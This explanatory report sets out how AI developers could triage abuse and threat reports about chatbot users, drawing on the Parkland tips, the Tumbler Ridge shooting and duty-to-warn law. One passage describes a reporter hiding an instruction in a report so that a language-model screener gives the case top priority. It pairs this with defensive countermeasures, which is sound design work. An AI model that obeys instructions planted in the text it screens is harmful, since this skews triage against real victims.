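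Between 2016 and 2022, the European Commission regularly checked how social media platforms were following the EU's code of conduct on hate speech. For these checks, specialist organisations reported some posts through the tools open to all users and others through channels reserved for trusted flaggers. In several rounds, platforms removed a larger share of the posts reported through the reserved channels. But the organisations did not assign posts to channels at random, so the posts in the reserved channels may have been clearer violations.

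A platform that ignores who sent a report could still act on a much larger share of trusted flaggers' reports than of ordinary users' reports, because trusted flaggers may choose better what to report. Suppose the platform removes 80% of clear violations and 20% of doubtful ones, whoever reports them. If clear violations make up 90% of a trusted flagger's reports and 30% of ordinary users' reports, the platform will act on 74% of the flagger's reports and 38% of the users' reports.

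Trusted flaggers approved under the Digital Services Act must publish yearly reports on the notices they sent and what the platforms did. These newer data don't settle whether the sender changes the response, because they don't show how the platforms would have treated the same notices from ordinary users. Platforms also disagreed with specialist organisations in the Commission's late-2025 test, so a sender's expertise doesn't guarantee that a platform will agree.

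A platform or AI developer could separate the effect of the sender's name from the effect of the report's quality fairly cheaply. It could remove the senders' names from a few hundred old reports and have new reviewers decide them again. If trusted flaggers' reports still succeeded more often, their reports were better, but if the gap disappeared, the original reviewers had been giving weight to the name. Priority is supposed to change only how soon someone reads a report, so equally good reports should lead to the same decision whoever sends them.

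### What a reporting form should ask for

These experiments tested hosting companies, network operators and website owners, not AI developers. CCDH's test of OpenAI used only one sender, so it can't show whether the sender changes the response. Still, the malware notices that worked are a reasonable starting point for a developer's reporting form. The table applies their contents to the case of the woman whose former partner writes his emails with a chatbot.

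| In Çetin's malware notices | In the woman's report | How it would help the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The infected page's web address and the server's internet address | Every email address, phone number and username the man has used | Staff can search for his account |
| The date and time of detection | When each email arrived, with the time zone | Staff can look first at chats from shortly before |
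| What the malware did | The full text of several emails, pasted and not summarised | Staff can search his chats for matching sentences |
| An explanation of the Asprox malware | The court order, the forty emails and his parking in her street | Staff can see why a polite draft may be dangerous |

The form should ask for these items in separate fields, because reporters can't be expected to know which details a company needs. It should also ask how the reporter knows that the man uses the chatbot, so that the woman can say a friend told her without vouching for it herself. Only the field for her contact details should be compulsory, since a victim who has only a phone number may still be right.

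Details in a report may matter even more to an AI developer than to a web host, because without them the developer may not find the account it would need to investigate.

A detailed report can also be false. Jhaveri's team describes an experiment in which researchers sent false abuse reports to 22 hosting companies, and three suspended the account or warned its owner despite the lack of evidence. A stalker who knows his victim well could fill in every field of a report form convincingly. Staff should use the details to find and read the relevant chats, and give those chats more weight than how well the reporter writes.

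### Priority lanes and people on their own

Giving known organisations priority makes everyone else wait longer unless the company adds staff. Suppose a developer's team can read 100 reports a day and has 300 waiting from the public. It would clear them in three days. If partner organisations begin sending 50 reports a day and the team reads those first, the same 300 would take six days, and the woman would wait twice as long.

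A developer could also prioritize people whose earlier reports proved accurate. This would work well for security researchers, who may report dozens of problems a year, but it would not help a stalking victim, who may write to the company only once and so has no track record.

A women's shelter or victims' charity with trusted status could submit a victim's report for her. Its staff would know which details to include and could give the developer a safe way to contact her. But she would have to find such a charity first, and it might have a waiting list. Charities are also scarcer in some countries and languages, so a developer that relied on them would serve some victims much better than others.

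Çetin's results give developers a reason not to leave individuals' reports until last. In the second campaign, the same detailed notice worked about as well from an unknown Gmail address as from StopBadware. If a developer's form gets the same facts from the woman that a charity would supply, the charity's name adds little to help staff investigate. The developer could keep its partner channel for organisations that send many reports at once, and reserve enough reviewers for the public that a surge in partner reports doesn't lengthen her wait.

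## Which reports should be handled first?

A developer that reads reports in order of arrival will sometimes leave a death threat waiting behind several hundred complaints about rude answers. Reading the most alarming-sounding reports first works better, but frightened people often write calmly, and a vague complaint may look serious only beside another one received months earlier. Staff therefore can't judge urgency well from a report's text alone and have to do some investigating first.

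### Two warnings before the Parkland shooting

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) received two tips about Nikolas Cruz before he killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018. Its deputy director, David Bowdich, had to explain to Congress what the FBI did with the tips, so the public account of how a large tip line failed is unusually detailed.

In September 2017, someone reported a YouTube comment in which a user named Nikolas Cruz wrote that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". According to Bowdich's (2018) written testimony to the Senate, an agent and a local officer interviewed the tipster and received a screenshot, and the agent then searched FBI databases and public sources. The FBI closed the lead on 11 October, believing it could not determine who had written the comment. It never asked YouTube for help, according to BuzzFeed News'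 *The FBI Says It Mishandled Multiple Tips About Nikolas Cruz*.

On 5 January 2018, a close friend of Cruz's family phoned the tip line, worried that he might shoot up a school. The operator found the YouTube comment and consulted her supervisor, but the FBI closed the matter without telling its field offices or any local police, according to MPR News' *After mishandling Parkland shooter tip, FBI answers questions from Congress* (2018). According to a summary of Bowdich's briefing to House members, obtained by Fox News (2018), the operator asked none of the standard probing questions.

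The FBI operator connected the two tips, but nobody sent the name to an investigator, so her discovery led to no further work.

The staff also had little time. According to PBS, Senator Dick Durbin said the FBI was getting about 4,100 tips a day and had about 160 people on staff. If all 160 handled tips and each worked five eight-hour shifts a week, they had about 13 minutes per tip. Many other tips that Congress never held hearings about must have sounded just as bad and come to nothing.

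### Seven steps

An AI developer could guard against these failures with a fixed procedure.

1. Screen every report for immediate danger to life. A person or a program looks within minutes for any sign that someone may soon be killed or badly hurt. Nobody tries to decide yet whether the report is true, because that takes too long. The confirmation message should tell reporters in danger to call the emergency services, since the developer can't send anyone to their door.

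2. Identify the account. Staff search for the contact details and quoted messages in the report. If they find nothing, they ask the reporter for more and record the case as "account not found", which is different from "unfounded". They may also need to ask another company, as the FBI could have asked YouTube.

3. Join the report to what the company already has on the account, including classifier flags, bans, appeals, support emails and earlier reports. By Jane Doe's account, OpenAI never did this with her notice about her stalker.

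4. Preserve the records. Staff save a copy of the relevant chats before they warn or ban the user, because he may delete everything once he knows about the complaint. The copy stays locked unless the investigation goes ahead, and the company deletes it after a set time if the report comes to nothing.

5. Score severity, imminence and credibility separately. Severity is how bad the harm would be, imminence is how soon it could happen, and credibility is how likely the report is to be true.

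6. Give the case a deadline and a named owner. One person has to make a decision by a certain time or hand the case to another named person. The Parkland operator did talk to her supervisor, but the matter ended with their conversation.

7. Reopen the case when new facts arrive, such as a second report, a new flag or an arrest. The reporter needs a case number and an address that she can write to, so that her next message reaches the same file.

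The scores in the fifth step are more useful apart than combined. The table applies them to three invented reports.

| Report | Severity | Imminence | Credibility | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An anonymous message that a named user will attack a school tomorrow, with no evidence | High | High | Low | Find the account and read its latest chats within the hour |
| The woman with the forty emails, who attaches a court order | Medium | Medium | High | Assign an owner the same day and compare the emails with the man's chats |
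| A user's screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to make a poison, which he has no wish to use | High | Low | High | Pass it to the team that trains the model, with a deadline in days |

If staff averaged the scores, the three reports would score about the same, and the anonymous message might wait until the next day. But low credibility is a poor reason to delay a quick look at the account, since that look could make the message more or less credible. Because the message's credibility is low, staff shouldn't ban anyone until they have looked.

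The woman's scores can also change. If she writes again to say that the man now parks outside her house every night, the danger is more imminent, even though the emails are the same.

Reopening reports needs deadlines too, as the FBI's record with terrorism tips shows. In 2017, its field offices reviewed how they had handled such tips over the previous three years and found problems with 6% of them. Many of the mishandled tips then sat for more than a year without follow-up, the Daily Herald reported. After auditors from the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General asked why, the FBI re-examined the tips and opened investigations in some cases. The FBI was assessing its own work, so the true share of mishandled tips may have been higher than 6%.

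The auditors also criticised the FBI for having no comprehensive strategy for threats that could fit more than one category, such as terrorism and mental illness. An AI developer could easily have the same gap. If one team handles self-harm and another handles violence, a deluded user who threatens his former girlfriend might fall under both, and each team might assume the other is handling his case.

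### Judging credibility

Police forces, schools and some employers use threat assessment to judge whether someone who has caused concern is moving towards violence. Assessors give more weight to what the person has done, such as getting a weapon or following the target, than to how frightening his words are. The US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center regards such programmes as the best practice for preventing targeted attacks on schools, according to *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings*. This is a professional judgement and doesn't measure how often assessors are right.

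A developer's staff can use this approach by asking which parts of a report they could confirm. In the woman's case, they can check the court order with the court and compare the times of the forty emails with those of the man's chats. They can't confirm that he parks in her street, but she knows this first-hand and it fits the rest of her report. Her friend's remark that he uses the chatbot is second-hand, but finding his account would confirm it.

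School tip lines resemble a developer's inbox more than the FBI does, because students can anonymously report nearly anything. As of 2024, 34 American states had one. *Bullying, Suicide, Substance Use, and Mass Harm* (Thulin, Goodrum and colleagues, 2026) describes how North Carolina's works. Crisis counsellors read each tip and question the sender through an encrypted chat. They decide whether the tip needs an immediate response or can wait for school hours, and send it to the right people. The school or agency investigates, and somebody logs the outcome before the tip is closed.

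The two-way chat would suit AI developers because it lets someone making a report answer follow-up questions without giving their name. The FBI's call taker could have learned more from the family friend by asking such questions.

Thulin and colleagues had research assistants hand-code a random sample of 2,739 of the 18,024 tips the system received between November 2019 and May 2023. About 11% were irrelevant, such as complaints about the car pick-up line. Of the other 2,438, 32% described more than one kind of concern, although the system makes students choose a single category from a list of 46. Counsellors were more likely to rate tips with several concerns as life-threatening.

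This is a good reason not to let the category a reporter selects decide which queue the report joins. A student who selects "bullying" may mention a gun in the third sentence. It is weaker evidence that reports with several concerns involve more danger, because the counsellors based their ratings partly on the same text. Their ratings show what experienced people take seriously, but the study did not follow up on the tips to see which threats were real. The 11% figure is also not an estimate of how many tips were false, since a student can invent a relevant story.

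There is some evidence that the North Carolina system prevents harm. An evaluation of its records from 2019 to 2023, summarised in the review *Securing schools, protecting minds*, credits it with 1,039 confirmed mental health interventions, 38 averted acts of school violence and six prevented school attacks. If the evaluation covered roughly the same 18,000 tips, the system averted one act of violence for every 400 to 500 tips and led to one mental health intervention for every 17. However, the evaluation relied on retrospective administrative data, and it is uncertain whether students who planned attacks would have carried them out.

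Even with those doubts, the figures suggest that a developer that invites reports of threats will probably hear about many people who are mainly a danger to themselves. Schools introduced tip lines because of mass shootings, but suicide and self-harm came up more often in the sample than anything else. The developer therefore needs staff who know how to respond to people at risk of harming themselves.

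### An invented week of 10,000 reports

The rarity of real emergencies affects triage. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports a week, and 50 of them concern a real and imminent danger to someone. The first screen catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Real imminent danger | No imminent danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first screen | 45 | 498 | 543 |
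| Not flagged | 5 | 9,452 | 9,457 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

About 8% of the flagged cases are real, even though the screen is accurate about 95% of the time. False alarms outnumber real cases because real cases are a small share of the reports screened. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 543 flagged cases, the reviews take about 271 hours a week, which is full-time work for seven people.

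Nobody outside the companies knows how many cases are dangerous, and the developers may not know either. If there were five a week instead of 50, the screen would still flag about 504 reports, but fewer than 1% of them would be dangerous. The staff would have nearly as much work and find almost nothing, and after a few months they might start dismissing cases too quickly.

Joining records can improve these odds a great deal. Suppose an earlier flag on the account is ten times as likely in a real case as in a false alarm. Before the reviewer checks for a flag, the odds that a case is real are 45 to 498, or about 0.09. Finding one multiplies the odds by ten, to about 0.9, which raises the probability that the case is real from about 8% to about 47%.

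To do the same calculation with numbers of people, suppose 30% of the real cases have an earlier flag, compared with 3% of the false alarms. Then 13 or 14 real cases and 15 false alarms have a flag, and the reviewer should open those 28 or so files first. Among the cases with no flag, the probability that a case is real falls only from 8% to 6%, so she should take little reassurance from a clean record.

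Multiplying the odds by ten is correct only if the first screen is equally likely to pick out accounts with and without an earlier flag, among real cases and false alarms considered separately. If the screening program already gives extra points for an earlier flag, a reviewer who raises the odds again because of that flag is counting some of the same evidence twice. The developer could avoid this by having the program list the facts it used.

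The hardest cases are the five real ones that the screen missed, which are somewhere among 9,457 unflagged reports. If staff reread a random 200 of those reports each week, they would find one of the five about every ten weeks. This would help them estimate how many real cases the screen misses, but it is a poor way to rescue victims. A victim has a better chance if she can reply "you have misunderstood, he has a gun" and her reply goes to a person.

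Rereading unflagged reports may also reveal dangers the screen wasn't designed to catch. The puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 didn't describe a threat to anyone, so a screen for violence would have given them the lowest priority.

### Why urgent cases need their own queue

How long a case waits depends mostly on how much spare capacity the team has. Queueing theory has a simple formula for the average time, *W*, between a case's arrival and its completion:

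*W* = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The formula treats the team as one reviewer who handles cases one at a time. It assumes that cases arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. If the team can handle 100 cases a day and 90 arrive, the average time is 2.4 hours. If 99 arrive, it is 24 hours. Ten percent more cases make the average time ten times as long because a team with almost no spare capacity is slow to catch up after a busy morning.

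Suppose that five of the 99 cases are urgent and the reviewer always handles them first, even if she has to put another case aside. The other 94 cases no longer delay the urgent ones, which take an average of 1 / (100 − 5) of a day, or about 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the work itself. The average for the other cases rises from 24 hours to about 25. If the reviewer finished her current case before turning to an urgent one, the urgent cases would take about 29 minutes on average.

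An urgent queue works only while it stays short. If 90 of the 99 cases counted as urgent, they would take 2.4 hours on average, and the woman who needed help within minutes would again be waiting among many others. A reporter's answers should get the report looked at quickly, but because people naturally regard their own cases as urgent, staff must then be free to move it to the ordinary queue.

The seven reviewers in the invented week are too few. They can handle 560 cases a week and receive 543, which keeps them busy 97% of the time. By the same formula, a case would take nearly ten hours on average, including the wait, and an eighth reviewer would cut that to under two. Real teams work in parallel and in shifts, so the exact hours would differ. Shifts make the shortage worse. Staffing one desk day and night takes more than four full-time people, so seven reviewers can't staff two.

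### How many people read the reports?

OpenAI does not appear to have published the size of its review team, but it says in *Helping people when they need it most* that it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to "a small team" that can ban accounts. That fits the Pulitzer Center article on the overstretched team.

OpenAI says trained reviewers look at the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, give it a lower priority, act on it or escalate it. A limited number of cases get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. These steps are sensible, and several resemble the procedure above. But they only help if reviewers have time to open the case, and OpenAI gives no figures for how many cases are waiting or for how long.

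Both accounts are mostly about conversations OpenAI's own systems flagged. It isn't clear whether the people who review those conversations also read external reports. If they do, they have to divide their time between reports from the public and everything the classifiers find.

### Language models as first reviewers

The best argument for automating the first screen is the staff time it would otherwise take. At two minutes each, 10,000 reports would take 333 hours to screen. That would require more than eight full-time staff, more than the later reviews need. A language model can read every report within seconds of its arrival, at night and in most languages. This would have helped the Burmese speakers whom Facebook failed in 2017 a great deal.

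There is little public evidence on how well models rank reports. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Replacing Online Moderators, But It's Bad at the Job* (2025) describes AI as poor at moderation, but models have improved considerably since then, and moderating posts is a different task from ranking reports. OpenAI has tested a model on a task closer to triage, summarising the safety-related parts of a user's conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality.

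The lower score is more worrying, because a summary that gets a fact wrong could lead a reviewer to investigate an innocent person, while one that leaves out a detail may still lead her to the right conversation. An average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries have a trivial slip, or that most are perfect and a few are badly wrong. OpenAI was also summarising users' own words. An accusation from a stranger is harder to summarise, because the model has to distinguish what the reporter saw, what she heard from a friend and what she fears.

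A malicious reporter could also manipulate the model by hiding an instruction in the report to give the case top priority, or by learning which phrases raise the score and using all of them. Human reviewers can be fooled too, but the same trick won't work on every one of them.

The developer can limit the damage by restricting what the model may do alone. It could let the model move a report up the queue or send it to a slower one, but allow only a person to close a report that names someone in danger. Each week, staff could add invented reports to the queue, some of them understated and badly spelled, and count how many the model ranks correctly. They could also hide the model's ranking from half of the reviewers to check whether reviewers judge cases for themselves or just agree with the model.

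### False reports and mass reporting

Figures on how often people send AI developers malicious reports are hard to find. The earlier tests on web hosts and X show that companies can be fooled, but they don't measure how many people try to fool them.

Reading the reported user's chats can expose a false report. If the woman's stalker accuses her of planning to poison him and her chats contain only recipes and work emails, the developer has no misuse to punish, though the review has taken some staff time and intruded on her privacy. Reading chats works badly when innocent ones look suspicious. A stalking victim may ask a chatbot how to find out where a man lives now, when he will be in court and whether his car has a tracker, and her stalker might ask the same things about her. Reviewers should therefore check whether the two people have reported each other and look for the court order before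 deciding which of them is in danger.

A more determined stalker could open an account in her name, type threats into it and report them, so that the chats match his report. To detect this, staff can check when the account was opened, whether it has any ordinary use and who pays for it. A two-day-old account containing only threats deserves more suspicion than one that also contains a year of homework questions.

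Mass reporting is a different tactic, in which many people complain about one target, hoping their numbers will persuade the company. Suppose 300 followers of an angry blogger report the same user in one afternoon. If the seven reviewers treated these as 300 cases, the work would take 150 hours, more than half of their combined week. Real emergencies, such as somebody else's stalking report, could be delayed even if the company never banned the blogger's target.

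Developers should group reports about the same account into one case and count the facts reported, not the messages. Suppose two people independently saw different things, and each one's report is ten times as likely if the accusation is true as if it is false. Together, their reports multiply the odds that it is true by 100, while two copies of the same rumour multiply them by only ten. Few people can know what a man types in a private chat, so 300 accusers can't all be witnesses, and most are probably repeating what the blogger told them.

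Grouping could also hide a real emergency, if one of the 300 is the target's sister and knows that he has bought a gun. A language model could help by picking out the messages that contain something new. Reports about answers from the developer's own model should each count separately, because 300 strangers who received the same dangerous answer are all witnesses, and their number shows how far the problem has spread. Grouping also helps with floods of machine-written bug reports.

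### Reading private chats because of an accusation

Every procedure that checks reports against chats intrudes on people's privacy. A stranger's accusation would be enough for staff to open someone's account. In the invented week, they would open the accounts of up to 498 people who posed no imminent danger to find 45 who did. Over a year, that is about 26,000 people, some of whom would have told the chatbot about an illness, an affair or a crime committed against them.

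Company staff already read users' chats for other reasons, but that is a poor defence of reading them in response to a report. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT prompts, including sensitive personal ones, to help improve OpenAI's models. Someone who dislikes having a stranger read her prompts to improve a product won't feel better about a second stranger reading them because her former husband complained. The existing practice does suggest that users have reason to ask for limits on who reads what.

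A better reply uses the threshold from the first section. If 8% of the flagged cases are real, reading a flagged user's chats does more good than harm when the harm it could prevent is more than about 11 times as bad as the intrusion on an innocent user. Most people would accept that trade for a threat to someone's life. They might refuse it for a complaint about one insulting email, so in that case the developer should not read the chats until the reporter provides more evidence.

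The developer can also reduce the intrusion by opening the account in stages. Software first searches the chats for the victim's name and for sentences from the emails, without showing anyone the rest. If it finds a match, a reviewer reads that conversation. To read the whole history, the reviewer needs a second person's approval and a written reason. OpenAI already limits reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. These measures protect users against leaks, but reviewers can still read their chats.

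Staged access will miss some people. A man who calls his victim "my ex" and rewrites every draft by hand would produce no match, so the software would clear him. When a report describes imminent danger, a reviewer should be allowed to go straight to the reported user's recent conversations, as long as she records why. For all other reports, the company has to accept that protecting several hundred innocent users a week may sometimes mean missing a guilty one until his victim writes again.

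## When should a report lead to a warning to police or to the person in danger?

Closing a dangerous user's account takes away one of his tools, but he can still go to the home of the person he is threatening. Staff who believe a report may therefore also have to decide whether to tell the police, that person, or both.

In the best-known example of that decision, OpenAI's automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, and there is no public sign that anyone outside the company had complained about it. The case is still relevant to external reports because staff need a threshold for calling the police however they learn about an account, and OpenAI has published only one.

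### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

The attacker, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. In June 2025, reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). They closed the account. The Wall Street Journal later reported that staff had debated telling the police and that OpenAI's leaders decided against it (cited in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

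On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

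OpenAI did not call the police in June because it saw no credible and imminent planning. It may have been right about imminence, since the attack was eight months away. Even a reviewer who foresaw the attack might have had to say it was not imminent. A test of imminence suits a man who writes that he will shoot somebody tonight, but it can exclude people who become dangerous over many months.

Families of the victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and teachers and students who survived filed another 30 in September. The survivors allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal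 recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

OpenAI answers that the plaintiffs quote her chats selectively. It says the chatbot refused over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These figures help OpenAI against the claim that its chatbot assisted her, but they may hurt it on whether it should have warned anyone, because each refusal was also a sign that something was wrong. How much depends on how many refusals came before June 2025 and how many concerned violence, and OpenAI's totals don't show either.

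OpenAI also says that after ChatGPT gave her a series of cautious replies in autumn 2025, she wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. If so, making ChatGPT stricter may have led her to switch to another chatbot. A warning to the police would have had some value whichever chatbot she used.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the parties to publish court papers that quote the chats, with narrow redactions. Outsiders will be able to judge some of the warning signs, though the complete logs are still in a separate dispute.

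### How OpenAI changed its threshold

In 2025, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI's public position was that a human reviewer who found an imminent threat to others could report the user to law enforcement. By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had adopted more flexible criteria, which don't require a user to spell out a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had closed in June 2025 under the new criteria.

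OpenAI repeated the flexible criteria in its April 2026 policy, which still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, so the main change is in the evidence needed to meet that threshold. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has bought a rifle, that his former employer ruined his life and that people will soon know his name. He hasn't given a date or explicitly named a target, so a reviewer who read the old test strictly could close his account without calling the police. The new test allows her to infer a plan from his statements taken together and call the police.

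According to O'Leary, OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so probably before the attack. She doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had closed under the old criteria. A developer that lowers its threshold should review such accounts, at least those that staff had argued about. There would be few of them, and most of the reading would already have been done.

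O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. Sam Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. But according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*, the April policy doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge or any other specific attack, so readers can't see how OpenAI would apply its criteria to a real case.

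Equally specific criteria from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI are hard to find. Google has long said that it may give a government agency information if it reasonably believes this can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and has given school shootings and bomb threats as examples. This explains when Google is willing to share data, but not what evidence in a report would lead its staff to contact the authorities. OpenAI gives victims a partial answer about whether a report could lead to a referral, and the other companies give almost none.

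Developers could improve on the "imminent" test by asking how likely serious violence is within, say, the next year, and using imminence only to decide how fast to act and whom to call. If an attack is planned for tonight, staff would call the emergency services. If a teenager has spent months imagining a massacre, it may be better to call a local threat assessment team, which can talk to the school and the family and find out whether there are guns in the house. Where no such team exists, the decision is harder because the developer has to choose between calling the police and calling no one.

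### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or a little more than two a day. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company didn't name the countries or agencies that received the referrals. It also didn't separate threats against particular people from broader plots, count arrests or charges, or give a total for an earlier quarter.

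OpenAI also didn't say how many of the 200 referrals turned out to be mistaken, so a reader can't tell whether they prevented attacks or frightened innocent people. It didn't say how many began with an external report, either. That number would matter most to a stalking victim, since OpenAI's own classifiers could have flagged all 200.

The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" but has not committed to specific figures, according to Rijo.

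### Three arrests

OpenAI linked to news reports of two cases to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. In one, according to the police, a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo talked to ChatGPT over about two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then killing himself. BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* quotes a message in which he said he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his son, but the person refused because the boy was a child.

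OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police arrested the man on 19 June 2026, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026). He spent 54 days in custody. A court then released him because the investigation had run late, but ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son, according to Manşet Haber's *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026).

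His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is serious because the meaning of "How would I do it?" depends on whether the user raised the subject himself or the chatbot had suggested a crime story. The replies could also show whether the chatbot calmed him down or encouraged him, which OpenAI has an interest in not revealing. Experts interviewed for *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the importance of the whole conversation.

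But police don't need a complete transcript to check on a child that afternoon. The developer could send the most alarming messages at once, with enough of the replies to make sense of them, and preserve everything else. Investigators and the defence could then obtain the full record through a court. The man was released because of delay, so his release doesn't show whether he meant what he wrote. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to the jailing of a desperate man who was never going to act.

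A case in Florida is much clearer. A 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and recorded details of the places she went. OpenAI reported him, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He had given a target and a deadline, so his messages would probably have met OpenAI's old threshold too.

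An elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg on 3 April after he asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted France, though it isn't clear whether OpenAI had alerted the FBI. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and doctors admitted him to hospital against his will, according to Particle News. A developer could count this as a false alarm, or as a success because a sick man got treatment, which is one reason a bare count of "successful" referrals would be hard to interpret.

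These three cases can't show how often referrals are right, because arrests make the news and police visits that find no threat usually don't.

### From therapists to chatbot companies

The legal argument for a duty to warn starts with a murder in California. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

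In American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence unless they have a "special relationship" with the dangerous person or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a suit brought by the parents of a woman killed by a therapist's patient, California's supreme court held in 1976 that treating a patient creates such a relationship. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person, telling the police or taking some other step. California's legislature later limited the duty to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

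The case for extending this duty to chatbot companies is based on similarities with therapy. Users confide in chatbots, and once a reviewer has read a threat, the company knows something that the potential victim doesn't know and can't find out. Passing it on takes very little effort. OpenAI has also chosen to look for such threats and hired experts to assess them, so it can't easily claim that it's unable to do this.

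In a motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a school shooting, OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn", according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). It has made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI's position does differ from a therapist's in ways that support its argument. A therapist meets perhaps a few dozen patients and can ask them questions, while an OpenAI reviewer reads text from a stranger and can't see the writer's face to help tell a confession from a short story.

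OpenAI has also argued that the Tumbler Ridge cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If it wins that argument, a California precedent about therapists may matter less.

Given what OpenAI says it knew in June 2025, even a therapist might not have owed a duty under California's narrower rule, unless the chats pointed to particular victims. An external report can identify a victim. When a woman writes to a developer that a named user is stalking her, she is a reasonably identifiable victim. If staff then find a serious threat to her in his chats, her case is closer to Tarasoff than the Tumbler Ridge cases are. If the company has told her that it is looking into the matter, as OpenAI allegedly told Jane Doe, she could also argue that she relied on its promise and took fewer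 precautions. No court appears to have decided whether either argument works against a chatbot company.

### Testing the objections

People who oppose a duty to warn worry that it would lead to false accusations, dangerous police visits, and surveillance, and would discourage users from seeking help. The evidence is stronger for some of these concerns than for others.

A malicious reporter could use the developer to send police after an innocent person. Police are more likely to believe an accusation forwarded by a well-known company than one the reporter makes directly. The experiment in which three of 22 web hosts acted on bogus complaints suggests that some developers would also act on false reports. Developers should therefore refer users to police only because of what staff have confirmed. The referral should also separate what the reporter claims from what staff read in the chats, so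 that an officer doesn't mistake the reporter's claims for the developer's own findings.

Police visits can be deadly. In December 2017, a hoax caller told police in Wichita, Kansas, that a man had shot his father and was holding hostages. An officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, an unarmed man who had come to the door and had nothing to do with the call. One case doesn't show how common such deaths are, and no public data cover police visits that followed a developer's referral. A developer can reduce the risk by describing the danger accurately. It should tell police if nothing in the chats suggests that the user has a weapon, and it should mention any sign that he is mentally ill. Police may then send a crisis team or two officers in daylight instead of an armed unit.

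The objection about seeking help has some statistical support from research on therapists. *Doing Their Duty*, a 2014 paper by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states before and after they introduced duty-to-warn laws for therapists and estimated that mandatory laws raised homicides by 5%. Patients may have kept quiet about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients likely to voice them. States differ in many other ways that affect murder rates, so this evidence is suggestive, not conclusive.

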